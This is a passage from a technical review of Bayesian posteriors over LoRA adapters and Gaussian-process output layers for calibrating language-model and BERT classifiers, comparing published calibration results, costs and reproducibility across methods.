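Yang and colleagues point out that choosing when to stop training requires a validation set, and that Laplace-LoRA still helps at the step where test accuracy is highest. In a second experiment, they set aside a fifth of the training data and kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. The point estimate still had an NLL of 2.75 on Winogrande-small and 2.43 on Winogrande-medium, compared with 0.66 and 0.55 for Laplace-LoRA with $\lambda$ tuned on the same held-out data. The gaps were far smaller on ARC-Easy (0.54 against 0.41) and OpenBookQA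 (0.71 against 0.62).

The reply is valid but limited. Stopping at the best accuracy doesn't prevent overconfidence, because accuracy can keep improving while the NLL gets worse, as Guo and colleagues saw on photographs. Stopping at the best validation NLL would be a tougher baseline. Validation data also makes it possible to use temperature scaling, which was very competitive in this experiment.

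More recent evidence supports the claim that scarcity matters. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, on nested versions of Winogrande. The Bayesian methods had better uncertainty scores than the point estimates when the training set was small, but the scores converged as it grew. However, runs in this benchmark last 5,000 steps of four examples unless stated otherwise, which means 125 passes over the smallest version (160 examples) and about two over the largest (10,234). Because the smaller training sets were also repeated more, the experiment can't show whether scarcity or repetition made the posterior useful.

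The same benchmark includes an active-learning test with even less data, in which the model starts with ten labeled examples and repeatedly chooses ten more for people to label. Each round trains a new adapter for 1,000 steps, so the first ten examples go through the model hundreds of times, and the test again combines scarce data with heavy repetition. Every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA improved the NLL. The benchmark paper suggests this may be because so few examples give a poor estimate of the curvature.

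### Too little confidence in stronger models

Laplace-LoRA can also overcorrect, and reruns on other models show a pattern. The table collects ARC-Easy results from four publications, ordered by the point estimate's accuracy. Mistral-7B is an open model from 2023. The Qwen2.5-7B figures come from *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025).

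| Model | Source | Accuracy, point estimate | ECE, point estimate | ECE, Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Samplawski and colleagues, 2026 | 80.7% | 16.8% | 5.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | Yang and colleagues, 2023 | 84.7% | 13.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Cong and colleagues, 2025 | 88.4% | 10.5% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Samplawski and colleagues, 2026 | 90.5% | 8.4% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Yang and colleagues, 2023 | 90.7% | 8.5% | 21.6% |
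| Qwen2.5-7B | Samplawski and colleagues, 2025 | 95.6% | 4.2% | 33.8% |

Laplace-LoRA's calibration on this set was worse for better models. In the last four rows the ECE is larger than the error rate, so part of it must come from underconfidence. Qwen2.5-7B answered about 95% of the questions correctly with an average confidence between 60% and 71%. The NLL still fell in every row but the last, because the point estimates included a few extremely confident mistakes and averaging reduced that confidence.

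The Fisher matrix offers a plausible explanation. A strong model soon becomes certain of its answers to nearly every easy science question in its training set, so the curvature of its loss shrinks, and maximizing the marginal likelihood then gives a low $\lambda$. This makes the posterior very wide, even around weights that answer the test questions well. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, and Laplace-LoRA does better on other question sets. On Qwen2.5-7B, it cut the ECE from 6.4% to 1.9% on OpenBookQA and from 16.1% to 4.8% on Winogrande-medium.

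### What it costs

Fitting the posterior adds little time or memory to fine-tuning. In the 2023 experiments, 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on Winogrande-small took 8,287 seconds without collecting the Kronecker factors and 8,442 seconds with them. The largest increase in time was 14%, on OpenBookQA. Memory use rose by 1% to 4%, in one case from 8.34 to 8.43 gigabytes. These runs collected the factors ten times, once every 1,000 steps, but a user needs them only once. Cong and colleagues object that even a single extra pass requires the training data, which may no longer be available.

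Those figures exclude prediction, which is the most demanding step. Computing the matrix $J$ requires gradients of the logits for every test input, so the model needs a backward pass as well as a forward pass. In the tests on Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion weights, Laplace-LoRA's peak memory at prediction time grew much faster with model size than any other method's. On Qwen2.5-32B it exceeded the 80 gigabytes of a data-centre graphics processor, even with one question at a time and the model's weights compressed to 8 bits.

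The method was practical on the original question sets because they have only two to four possible answers, so $J$ has only two to four rows. For free text, Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and with 6 million adapter weights the full matrix would hold 192 billion numbers for every generated token. A posterior over the output layer alone would avoid the backward pass, but that layer accounted for very little of the uncertainty in the Llama-2 experiments.

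## Variational and training-free posteriors over adapters

A Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on the fine-tuned weights, so if fine-tuning has overfitted, the Gaussian has a bad centre whatever its width. This is the main objection Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) raise in *BLoB*. They argue that when the mean is estimated first and the spread afterwards, the quality of the first estimate limits the second.

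Wang and colleagues also found Laplace-LoRA hard to reproduce. When they reran it on Llama-2-7B, the ECE on ARC-Easy was 33.3%, compared with the 5.4% that Yang and colleagues had reported. This exceeds the error rate of 20%, so part of it must be underconfidence. Underconfidence is therefore not limited to the stronger models on which other groups found it. On ARC-Challenge, training failed under the settings used for all the other methods, and Wang and colleagues had to give Laplace-LoRA its own learning rate, dropout rate and stopping point.

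### Learning the mean and the spread together

Variational inference chooses a family of distributions $q$ over the weights $W$ and fits the parameters of $q$ by gradient descent. The quantity to minimise is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid W)] + \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The first term is the average loss on the training data $\mathcal{D}$ when the weights are drawn from $q$. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from the prior $p$, and it grows without limit as $q$ narrows to a point. Reducing the noise in the weights therefore tends to lower the first term but raise the second.

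Suppose the loss is exactly quadratic in a single weight, with curvature $h$, and the prior variance is $\sigma_p^2$. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ adds $h\sigma^2/2$ to the average loss, and the divergence contributes $\sigma^2/2\sigma_p^2 - \log\sigma$. The sum is smallest at

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{h + 1/\sigma_p^2}$$

which is also the Laplace variance. The two methods can therefore differ only because a real loss is not quadratic. Variational training measures the loss at some distance from the mean, where the Laplace approximation uses only the curvature at one point, and it can move the mean towards weights that still work when noise disturbs them.

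BLoB (Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation) applies this to the adapter product $BA$. Each entry of $A$ is an independent Gaussian with its own learned mean and standard deviation, and $B$ is trained in the ordinary way. Wang and colleagues add no noise to $B$ because it starts at zero to preserve the pretrained model, and noise would disturb the model from the first step. The noise in $A$ has no effect while $B$ is zero, and its effect increases gradually as $B$ grows.

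The extra standard deviations increase the number of trained parameters by about 40%, or 1.6 million for Qwen2.5-7B. Each training step draws the noise once, then randomly flips signs to give every example in the batch a different version of it. Fine-tuning takes 8% to 21% longer than with plain LoRA. To make a prediction, BLoB runs the model ten times, each with a separate draw of the noise, and averages the probabilities.

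Predicting with the learned means alone, without any draws, separates the effect of training from that of averaging over weights. On Winogrande-small, the ECE of Llama-2-7B was 29.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, 20.6% with BLoB's means and 9.4% with ten draws. The corresponding NLLs were 3.17, 0.91 and 0.63. Across the six question sets, the means alone gave between 39% and 53% of the total reduction in ECE. They gave 74% to 89% of the reduction in NLL, excluding BoolQ, where there was almost nothing to gain. Most of the extremely confident mistakes had thus disappeared before any averaging over weights, which supports the objection to a two-stage posterior. Much of BLoB's benefit therefore comes from better training, and a user can get that part with a single forward pass.

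BLoB ignores correlations between the entries of $A$. On a quadratic loss, the best Gaussian without correlations is the diagonal Laplace approximation, which gave worse calibration than using no posterior. Yet Cong and colleagues measured an average ECE of 5.4% for BLoB on Llama-3.2-3B, where the diagonal Laplace approximation had 19.9%. Ignoring correlations is evidently less harmful when the mean can adjust to the noise during training.

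### One noise level for a finished adapter

If the mean matters so much, the spread may not need millions of learned numbers. In *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), largely the same group, set the spread with a single number. They take any trained adapter and search for the largest noise level $\sigma$ that leaves its performance nearly unchanged.

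The noise has to be comparable across the directions in which the adapter acts, so the method takes the singular value decomposition $B = U\,\text{diag}(d)\,V^\top$ and replaces the pair $B, A$ with $U\,\text{diag}(d)$ and $V^\top A$, which have the same product. It then adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma/d_i$ to row $i$ of the second matrix, and multiplying by $d_i$ cancels the division. For example, with $d = (2,\ 0.1)$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the two rows get noise of 0.05 and 1, and the full weight matrix gets noise of 0.1 in both directions. If both rows got the same noise, the noise in the full matrix would be twenty times as large in one direction as in the other.

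A binary search of at most five rounds then finds the largest $\sigma$ that changes the NLL on 500 training examples by no more than 0.3%. The search needs no gradients, and every layer gets the same $\sigma$. On one A100 GPU, it took 20 to 24 minutes with a batch size of four and 7 to 15 minutes with larger batches. Fine-tuning took under 6 minutes on Winogrande-small and 108 minutes on BoolQ. Prediction again takes ten passes.

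Shi and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to a form of variational inference if the NLL is convex in $\sigma$ near zero and the prior is centred on the trained weights. Each possible weight on the divergence term then matches some tolerance, but the choice of 0.3% is empirical. A percentage is also awkward for an overfitted adapter, because when the NLL on the training examples is nearly zero, the tolerance is too. Shi and colleagues note that such adapters can take a larger tolerance.

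On Llama-3.1-8B, adding the noise to ordinary fine-tuned weights lowered the ECE from 16.4% to 11.6% on ARC-Challenge and from 9.8% to 7.2% on OpenBookQA. Adding it to BLoB's means lowered the ECE more, from 12.4% to 6.5% and from 6.4% to 2.7%. On all six question sets, the NLL with this single noise level was within 0.03 of full BLoB's, so the learned standard deviations seem to have added very little beyond their effect on the means during training. The shape of the noise also mattered little, since equal noise on every entry of $A$ gave a slightly better average rank on NLL and a slightly worse one on accuracy and ECE.

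### How much of the adapter needs to be random?

ScalaBL, the method of Samplawski and colleagues from 2025, gives a similar answer from the other direction, by learning a very small posterior during fine-tuning. It inserts a random vector $s$ between the two adapter matrices:

$$W = W_0 + B\,\text{diag}(s)\,A$$

Only $s$ is random, and its length is the rank of the adapter. At rank 8, each adapted matrix needs eight means and eight standard deviations, so the 57 adapted matrices of Qwen2.5-7B require 912 extra numbers, compared with 1.6 million for BLoB. A rank-8 adapter is a sum of eight rank-one changes to the weight matrix, and ScalaBL models uncertainty about the size of each change but not about its direction.

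Despite this limitation, ScalaBL's ECE was within 1.5 percentage points of BLoB's on every question set. Allowing correlations between the entries of $s$ did not help and raised the ECE on Winogrande-small from 8.9% to 13.3%. ScalaBL saves much less memory than the parameter counts suggest, because the frozen model takes up most of the memory. Training on Winogrande-small took 22.8 gigabytes and 1,050 seconds with ScalaBL, and 23.5 gigabytes and 1,064 seconds with BLoB. Both methods need ten passes at prediction time.

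Cong and colleagues make every entry of both $A$ and $B$ random and still add less than 1% to the time of a training step. They replace the usual optimizer, AdamW, with IVON, which was already a variational method for training whole networks. IVON evaluates each gradient at a random draw of the weights and keeps a running estimate $h$ of the curvature for each weight. The estimate adjusts the size of the training steps, and it also gives the variance:

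$$v = \frac{1}{\lambda(h + \delta)}$$

Here $\delta$ is the weight decay and $\lambda$ acts as the number of training examples, not the prior precision as in the Laplace formulas. The formula has the form of a diagonal Laplace approximation, except that the curvature comes from noisy weights throughout training. Nothing extra has to be learned, but sampling weights requires storing one variance per weight. Prediction takes one pass with the mean weights or ten with sampled weights.

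IVON-LoRA then zeroes the 10% of entries with the largest variance in each adapter matrix. This pruning improves calibration noticeably and works better than random pruning. The published gains over AdamW therefore reflect both the new optimizer and the pruning, which the AdamW baseline did not receive.

*Bayesian-LoRA*, from 2026, uses the most flexible distribution of the group. It adapts inducing variables from sparse Gaussian processes, where a few values represent a whole function. A small random matrix $U$, 9 by 9 in the main experiments, represents each adapter matrix. Learned matrices $T_r$ and $T_c$ expand $U$ to full size, so that $A$ is $T_r U T_c$ plus Gaussian noise, and $B$ has its own $U$. The distribution of $U$ starts as a Gaussian and passes through a normalizing flow, an invertible function with learned parameters that can make the distribution non-Gaussian.

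All this adds about 0.42 million parameters to an adapter of 4.48 million and makes training take 1.23 times as long. Prediction with four draws takes 2.8 times as long as with plain LoRA. On OpenBookQA, removing the flow lowered accuracy from 81.6% to 79.0% and raised the NLL from 0.49 to 0.58, but the ECE barely changed (5.7% with the flow, 5.8% without). So the extra flexibility helped on this dataset, mainly by improving accuracy.

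### Comparisons on the same model

Three papers tested several of these methods on the six question sets that Yang and colleagues used. The table averages each measure over all six sets. The Qwen2.5-7B rows come from Samplawski and colleagues, the Llama-3.2-3B rows from Cong and colleagues, and the Llama-3.1-8B rows from Shi and colleagues. Only rows with the same model are comparable.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
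|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Point estimate | 87.9% | 10.1% | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Three separate adapters | 88.2% | 9.0% | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Laplace-LoRA | 86.6% | 15.5% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BLoB, ten draws | 88.0% | 3.7% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ScalaBL, ten draws | 87.6% | 4.0% | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Point estimate | 79.5% | 18.7% | 1.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Laplace-LoRA | 79.2% | 8.2% | 0.55 |
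| Llama-3.2-3B | BLoB, means only | 80.1% | 10.9% | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | BLoB, ten draws | 78.4% | 5.4% | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | IVON-LoRA, means only | 80.8% | 13.3% | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | IVON-LoRA, ten draws | 80.7% | 10.1% | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BLoB, means only | 85.6% | 9.1% | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BLoB's means with training-free noise | 85.8% | 4.4% | 0.39 |

The clearest evidence for learning a posterior during fine-tuning comes from the Qwen2.5-7B rows, where BLoB and ScalaBL cut calibration error by more than half and NLL by about two thirds at nearly the same accuracy. Laplace-LoRA's poor average comes mostly from underconfidence on the two ARC sets. It had the lowest ECE of all the methods on OpenBookQA and BoolQ.

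The Llama-3.2-3B rows show a tradeoff between accuracy and calibration. Averaging over BLoB's draws halved the ECE compared with using the means, but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. IVON-LoRA lost only 0.1 points, but its ECE remained almost twice as high as BLoB's. Its noise was apparently too small to change accuracy or calibration much. IVON-LoRA still made very confident mistakes on Winogrande-small, where its accuracy was 72.5% and its NLL was 1.04. A classifier with the same accuracy that gave every answer 72.5% confidence would have an NLL of 0.59.

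Some of the lost accuracy comes from using few draws. With Llama-2-7B on Winogrande-small, BLoB answered 70.9% of the questions correctly with its means, 66.3% with five draws and 69.1% with ten. The rest depends on the width of the posterior. Wang and colleagues report that the prior's standard deviation controls the trade-off in BLoB, and the tolerance controls it in the training-free method. Every method in this family has such a setting, and none of the papers derives its value from the data alone, which the marginal likelihood was meant to do for Laplace-LoRA.

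### Why results from different papers do not line up

Two published results for the same method can differ by more than the results for rival methods do. Samplawski and colleagues reran BLoB on Llama-2-7B with the frozen weights stored in 16 bits instead of the original 8. On Winogrande-small, ECE fell from 9.4% to 5.6% and accuracy fell from 69.1% to 64.9%. On ARC-Challenge, ECE rose from 9.6% to 14.1%. Each new figure is an average of three training runs, and accuracy on Winogrande-small varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 5 points.

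Training length also differs. BLoB and ScalaBL train for 5,000 steps, which is 31 passes over Winogrande-small for the 7-billion-weight models. Shi and colleagues stop after five passes, so there is less overfitting for a posterior to correct.

*Bayesian-LoRA*'s results on Llama-2-7B need the most careful interpretation. It has the highest accuracy on five of the six question sets, and on Winogrande-small it cuts the ECE from 30.8% to 4.9%. But it trains with label smoothing, which lowers the target for the correct answer from 100% to about 90% and so reduces confidence by itself. It also stops training at the best validation NLL. The paper says all the methods share these settings, yet its row for BLoB repeats the figures that Wang and colleagues published for 5,000 steps without a validation set. The point estimate's NLLs on the two Winogrande sets, 2.75 and 2.43, also match those Yang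 and colleagues reported for checkpoints with the best validation *accuracy*. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the posterior.

Despite its low ECE on Winogrande-small, *Bayesian-LoRA* has an NLL of 0.79 there, worse than both BLoB's 0.63 and the 0.69 from giving each answer a 50% probability. Its confidence matches its accuracy on average, but it must still have assigned very high confidence to some wrong answers.

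### Larger models

The largest model in these experiments is Qwen2.5-32B, which Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned on the same six question sets. *Bayesian-LoRA* also covers Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token. In the experiments described above, the largest models had 8 billion weights for the training-free method and 3 billion for IVON-LoRA.

On Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary fine-tuning was already much better calibrated. Its average ECE was 5.1%, compared with 4.4% for ScalaBL and 4.0% for BLoB, and both methods lost about half a point of accuracy. Training three separate adapters and averaging their predictions gave an ECE of 4.1% and the highest accuracy, 93.3%. This triples the training compute, but prediction takes three passes rather than ten.

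The improvement at 32 billion weights may be partly due to less repetition of the training data, so it doesn't necessarily mean that larger models need a posterior less. The 32-billion-weight runs used two examples per step instead of four for the same 5,000 steps, so they went through each dataset half as many times. On Winogrande-small, which still had about 16 passes, the point estimate's ECE was 12.9% and its NLL was 1.08, and BLoB reduced them to 7.5% and 0.44.

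### Using uncertainty to decide what to write next

All the methods so far attach a probability to a finished answer. In October 2026, *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* introduced BAYESER, which uses a posterior while the model is still generating text. A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them over many steps, in any order. At each step it predicts a token for every blank, and the decoder decides which predictions to keep. The kept tokens become context for all the others, so an early mistake can spread.

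BAYESER estimates curvature much as Laplace-LoRA does, but at the released model, without fine-tuning. It attaches adapters with $B = 0$ to the last one to four layers, which leaves the model's ordinary predictions unchanged. A small change to $A$ then has no effect on the output, so the data contain no information about $A$. As a result, $A$ keeps its prior variance, and only the variance of $B$ depends on the curvature. At each step, BAYESER averages the predictions of ten draws from this posterior. It first fills the blanks whose averaged predictions have the lowest entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over possible tokens. It uses the averaged confidence to set how many blanks to fill at once and the averaged probabilities to select the tokens.

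The ECE in these tests compares a whole output's success with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so it cannot be compared with the figures for single-token answers. With Dream-7B on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the usual confidence threshold gave an accuracy of 57.6% and an ECE of 29.2%. BAYESER gave an accuracy of 57.5% and an ECE of 23.5% with settings chosen for accuracy, and 56.7% and 16.3% with settings chosen for calibration. Without refitting, the same posterior lowered the ECE on HumanEval, another set of programming problems, from 30.9% to 20.2% with almost the same accuracy.

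Ordering the blanks by entropy helps even without a posterior. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, ordering by the unmodified model's entropy gave 78.2% accuracy and an ECE of 7.1%, compared with 78.0% and 7.2% for BAYESER's accuracy-oriented settings. Results with a second model, LLaDA-8B, were mixed. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, fell from 38.0% to 35.4%, and the ECE rose slightly.

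The width of the posterior matters even more here than in classification, because noise can damage the generated text. With uncertainty in four layers, a prior precision of 500 gave accuracies of 56% to 59% on the first 128 MBPP problems. Widening the posterior by lowering the precision to 200 reduced accuracy to 46%, and at 100 the model solved none of the problems. Uncertainty in a single layer was usually enough, and HumanEval then took 17 to 22 minutes to run, compared with 13 for the ordinary decoder and up to 53 with four layers.

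## The case for Gaussian-process output layers on pretrained encoders

A posterior over adapters slows prediction because the model has to run several times or compute gradients for every question. A Gaussian-process output layer needs only one forward pass, and its uncertainty comes from the distance between an input's representation and those of the training examples. Most tests of such layers on transformers use encoders, which turn a whole text or image into a vector for a classifier. These encoders are far smaller than the language models in the adapter experiments.

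### Equal probabilities as the safest guess

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a weather chatbot. It is trained only on weather questions, but its users can type anything. The labels on the weather questions carry no information about the right prediction for other text.

To work out what the chatbot should predict there, they need a loss. The ECE won't do, because a classifier can reach zero while ignoring its input. They use strictly proper scoring rules, which are losses whose expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. NLL is one, and the Brier score, based on the squared difference between the probabilities and the outcome, is another. Outside the training domain the true probabilities could be anything, so Liu and colleagues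 minimise the loss in the worst case:

$$\min_{p}\;\max_{p^*}\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,s(p, p^*)\,]$$

Here $p$ is the classifier's prediction, $s$ is the loss, and $p^*$ ranges over all label distributions that agree with the training data inside the training domain.

For an unfamiliar input, predicting equal probabilities for all classes minimizes the worst-case NLL. The loss is highest when the correct class is the one with the lowest predicted probability. The lowest of $K$ probabilities cannot exceed $1/K$, and it reaches $1/K$ only when all of them are equal. With 150 classes, equal probabilities give a loss of 5.0 whichever class is correct. A prediction of 90% for one class, with the rest shared equally, gives a loss of 0.1 if that class is correct and 7.3 if it isn't.

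Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, an extended version of the same work, prove this for a broad family of scoring rules that includes the Brier score. If $\pi(x)$ is the probability that $x$ belongs to the training domain, the best prediction overall is

$$p(y \mid x) = \pi(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(y \mid x) + \frac{1 - \pi(x)}{K}$$

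where $p_{\text{in}}$ is what the classifier has learned from its training data. Meinke and Hein had already built a classifier of this form from two densities, and the minimax result gives a reason for the formula.

Because the formula requires $\pi(x)$, Liu and colleagues infer that distance awareness, the ability to measure how far an input is from the training data, is a necessary condition for a good model. This inference is less rigorous than the theorem, since the proof does not involve distance and a second network trained to recognise unfamiliar inputs could also supply $\pi(x)$.

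The definition of distance awareness is loose too. A model counts as distance-aware if some measure of its uncertainty is a monotonic function of the average distance from the input to the training examples. Suppose half of the training examples sit at −5 on a line and half at 5. The average distance is 5 from both clusters and from the empty midpoint, so a model that met the definition would be equally uncertain in all three places. A Gaussian process with a narrow radial kernel is much more uncertain at the midpoint than at the clusters, which is surely what we want.

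The assumption of complete ignorance matters more for pretrained models. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that equal probabilities are a conservative choice. If a classifier trained to recognise trucks is given a pickup truck, for example, a prediction that leans towards "truck" is sensible. Pretraining makes such cases common, since a question far from the fine-tuning data may still resemble the pretraining data. The argument is strongest when the list of classes is closed and an unfamiliar input has no correct class, as when someone asks the weather chatbot for a joke. Liu and colleagues also limit the argument to settings where some test inputs come from outside the training distribution. Otherwise, they consider distance from the decision boundary a suitable measure of uncertainty.

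### How SNGP works

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) limits how much the hidden layers can distort distances and replaces the usual output layer with an approximate Gaussian process.

The limit on distortion relies on residual layers, which add their output to their input, so that $h(x) = x + g(x)$. Suppose $g$ changes by at most $\alpha$ times as much as its input does, with $\alpha$ below 1. The triangle inequality then gives

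$$(1-\alpha)\,\|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x) - h(x')\| \;\le\; (1+\alpha)\,\|x - x'\|$$

The lower limit prevents the layer from mapping different inputs to the same point, a failure known as feature collapse. The upper limit prevents tiny changes in the input from producing large changes in the representation.

These limits compound over layers. With twelve layers and $\alpha = 0.95$, the network may stretch a distance 3,000-fold or shrink it by a factor of four quadrillion, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a distance stays between 0.28 and 3.1 times its original size, but each layer can then do very little.

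Spectral normalization enforces the limit during training. After each step, it estimates the largest factor by which a weight matrix stretches any vector. If this exceeds a chosen bound $c$, it scales the whole matrix down so that the factor equals $c$. Liu and colleagues recommend the smallest $c$ that preserves accuracy. For their image networks they set it to 6, partly because the technique controls convolutional layers imprecisely. The proposition requires a value below 1, so it doesn't cover those networks.

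An exact Gaussian process would have to invert a matrix with one row and one column per training example. SNGP avoids this with random Fourier features. It computes $D$ cosines of the representation $h$,

$$\phi(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2\sigma^2}{D}}\,\cos(Wh + b)$$

where the entries of $W$ are random draws from a standard Gaussian, those of $b$ are random angles, and training changes neither. For two representations $h$ and $h'$, the product of a pair of cosines is

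$$2\cos(w\cdot h + b)\cos(w\cdot h' + b) = \cos\bigl(w\cdot(h - h')\bigr) + \cos\bigl(w\cdot(h + h') + 2b\bigr)$$

The last term averages to zero over the random angle. The first term averages to $e^{-\|h-h'\|^2/2}$, the radial kernel, over the Gaussian $w$. The inner product of the two feature vectors therefore approximates $\sigma^2$ times the kernel, and an ordinary linear classifier on these features approximates a Gaussian process.

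Because of the approximation, the logits return only roughly to zero far from the data. With 2,048 features, the number used for text, and $\sigma = 1$, the approximate kernel between two distant points varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The logits still stay bounded however far the representation moves, unlike those of a ReLU classifier, because cosines stay between −1 and 1.

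The third step is a Laplace approximation over the output weights. Their covariance is

$$\Sigma = \Bigl(\tau I + \sum_{n} p_n(1-p_n)\,\phi_n\phi_n^\top\Bigr)^{-1}$$

with $\tau$ the prior precision and $p_n$ the probability of the top class for training example $n$. One pass over the training data is enough to compute it, and all classes share the same matrix. The variance of a logit for a new input is $v = \phi^\top\Sigma\phi$, which is small if the input's features resemble those of many training examples.

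The factor $p_n(1-p_n)$ creates the same difficulty as in Laplace-LoRA. Suppose 100 training sentences have identical features, with $\tau = \sigma = 1$. If the classifier is 90% confident about each, the variance at that point falls from 1, its value for an unfamiliar input, to 0.1. If it is 99.9% confident, the variance falls only to 0.91. The variance therefore does much less to distinguish training examples from unfamiliar inputs when the classifier is nearly certain of its training examples.

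SNGP then divides the logits $m$ before the softmax:

$$p = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,v}}\right)$$

Kristiadi and colleagues used this same softening. Because all classes share one variance, $v$, it amounts to a separate temperature for each input. Ordinary temperature scaling uses a constant, but this temperature rises with distance from the training data, up to a ceiling, because $v$ cannot exceed its prior value. Predictions become nearly uniform mainly because the logits themselves shrink towards zero.

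The amplitude $\sigma$ scales all the variances together, and Liu and colleagues choose it by minimising NLL on held-out examples. They say it works much like the temperature in temperature scaling. SNGP therefore includes a correction that the ordinary classifiers in their comparisons didn't get, so its gains in ECE and NLL are less impressive than they look. AUROC is a better test of the method, because Liu and colleagues found that $\sigma$ had little effect on it.

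### BERT and out-of-scope queries

The best-known test on a transformer uses CLINC, a set of queries to a virtual assistant. It has 150 sentences for each of 150 intents, plus 1,500 out-of-scope queries that match none of the intents. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base, a 12-layer text encoder from 2018, on the in-scope sentences only. The 2022 results below are averages over ten random seeds. Accuracy is for in-scope queries, and the other columns cover in-scope and out-of-scope queries together.

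| Model | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 96.5% | 0.024 | 3.56 | 0.897 |
| Spectral normalization only | 95.4% | 0.037 | 3.57 | 0.922 |
| Gaussian-process layer only | 95.9% | 0.075 | 3.59 | 0.941 |
| SNGP | 96.6% | 0.014 | 1.22 | 0.969 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96.1% | 0.021 | 1.66 | 0.938 |
| Ensemble of ten plain models | 97.5% | 0.013 | 1.06 | 0.964 |
| Ensemble of SNGP models | 97.4% | 0.009 | 0.92 | 0.973 |

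An AUROC of 0.897 means that plain BERT was more confident about a random out-of-scope query than about a random in-scope one in 10.3% of pairs. SNGP reduced this to 3.1%. Its AUROC differed from that of the ten-model ensemble by less than the variation between seeds, and it needed only one forward pass.

The Gaussian-process layer alone gave more than half of the gain in AUROC, but it made calibration worse, tripling the ECE from 0.024 to 0.075. Neither component alone improved the NLL, but the two together cut it by two thirds.

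The appendix makes this interaction more puzzling. Liu and colleagues applied spectral normalization, with a bound of 0.95, only to BERT's pooler, a small dense layer that processes the final vector of a special classification token. They did not apply it to the twelve transformer layers because they found that pretraining had already made BERT preserve distances well and that further constraints might harm accuracy and calibration.

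The proposition about residual layers explains nothing here, because the pooler isn't a residual layer and a bound on its weights limits only how far it can stretch distances, not how far it can shrink them. A simpler explanation may be that limiting the stretch keeps distances in the range where the kernel's value still varies noticeably. The pooler's 768 outputs lie between −1 and 1, and two vectors with opposite extreme values in half of their entries are 39 apart. The kernel's width in these experiments was 2, so its value at that distance is practically zero. If fine-tuning spreads the representations out this far, even a familiar query can look remote from the training examples. The published ablations don't test this explanation.

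Liu and colleagues had good reason to be careful with the pretrained layers. Suppose a pretrained matrix stretches one direction by a factor of 10 and many others by a factor of 1. Limiting the largest stretch to 0.95 multiplies the whole matrix by 0.095, so the directions that barely exceeded the limit also shrink more than tenfold. The next layer then receives inputs unlike those it learned to process during pretraining. In the table, normalizing only the pooler, without a Gaussian process, lowered accuracy by 1.1 points.

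The comparison may also have been unfair. According to the appendix, SNGP trained for 40 passes over the data with a learning rate of 0.00005, compared with 150 passes at 0.0001 for "the original BERT model". It is unclear whether the plain model in the table used the longer schedule. If it did, some of SNGP's advantage could come from less overfitting.

On photographs, most of the improvement came from the Gaussian-process layer. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-100 images from house numbers rose from 0.799 to 0.835 with the Gaussian-process layer alone, and to 0.846 when spectral normalization was added. The ECE fell from 10.7% to 3.4% and 3.0%, respectively. The gain was smaller for a small convolutional network, not pretrained, that had to recognise DNA sequences from bacterial species absent from training. Its AUROC rose only from 0.640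 to 0.672 with both changes. Spectral normalization alone did at least as well on this task as the Gaussian-process layer alone, with an AUROC of 0.658 compared with 0.654. It also reduced the ECE from 4.9% to 2.5%, while the Gaussian-process layer reduced it to 4.1%. The larger gain on CLINC fits the idea that a distance-sensitive layer benefits from good pretrained representations, but the tasks differ in too many ways for this comparison to prove it.

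### Why attention can distort distances without limit

Another reason spectral normalization is less suited to transformers is that it limits only the weight matrices. Attention also multiplies token representations by one another, and no limit on the weights controls that product.

An attention layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value for each token, each a linear function of the token's vector. The output for token $i$ is a weighted average of all the values, where the weights are the softmax of the dot products $q_i \cdot k_j$ divided by a constant. A global Lipschitz bound would be a single number $L$ such that the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input.

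Take three tokens that are single numbers, 0, $t$ and $-t$, and let queries, keys and values equal the tokens themselves. The first token has a dot product of 0 with all three, so each gets a weight of one third and the output is 0. Now raise the first token by a tiny amount $\delta$. Its dot products with the others become $t\delta$ and $-t\delta$, which shifts weight towards the token at $t$, and the output rises by

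$$\left(\frac{2t^2}{3} + \frac{1}{3}\right)\delta$$

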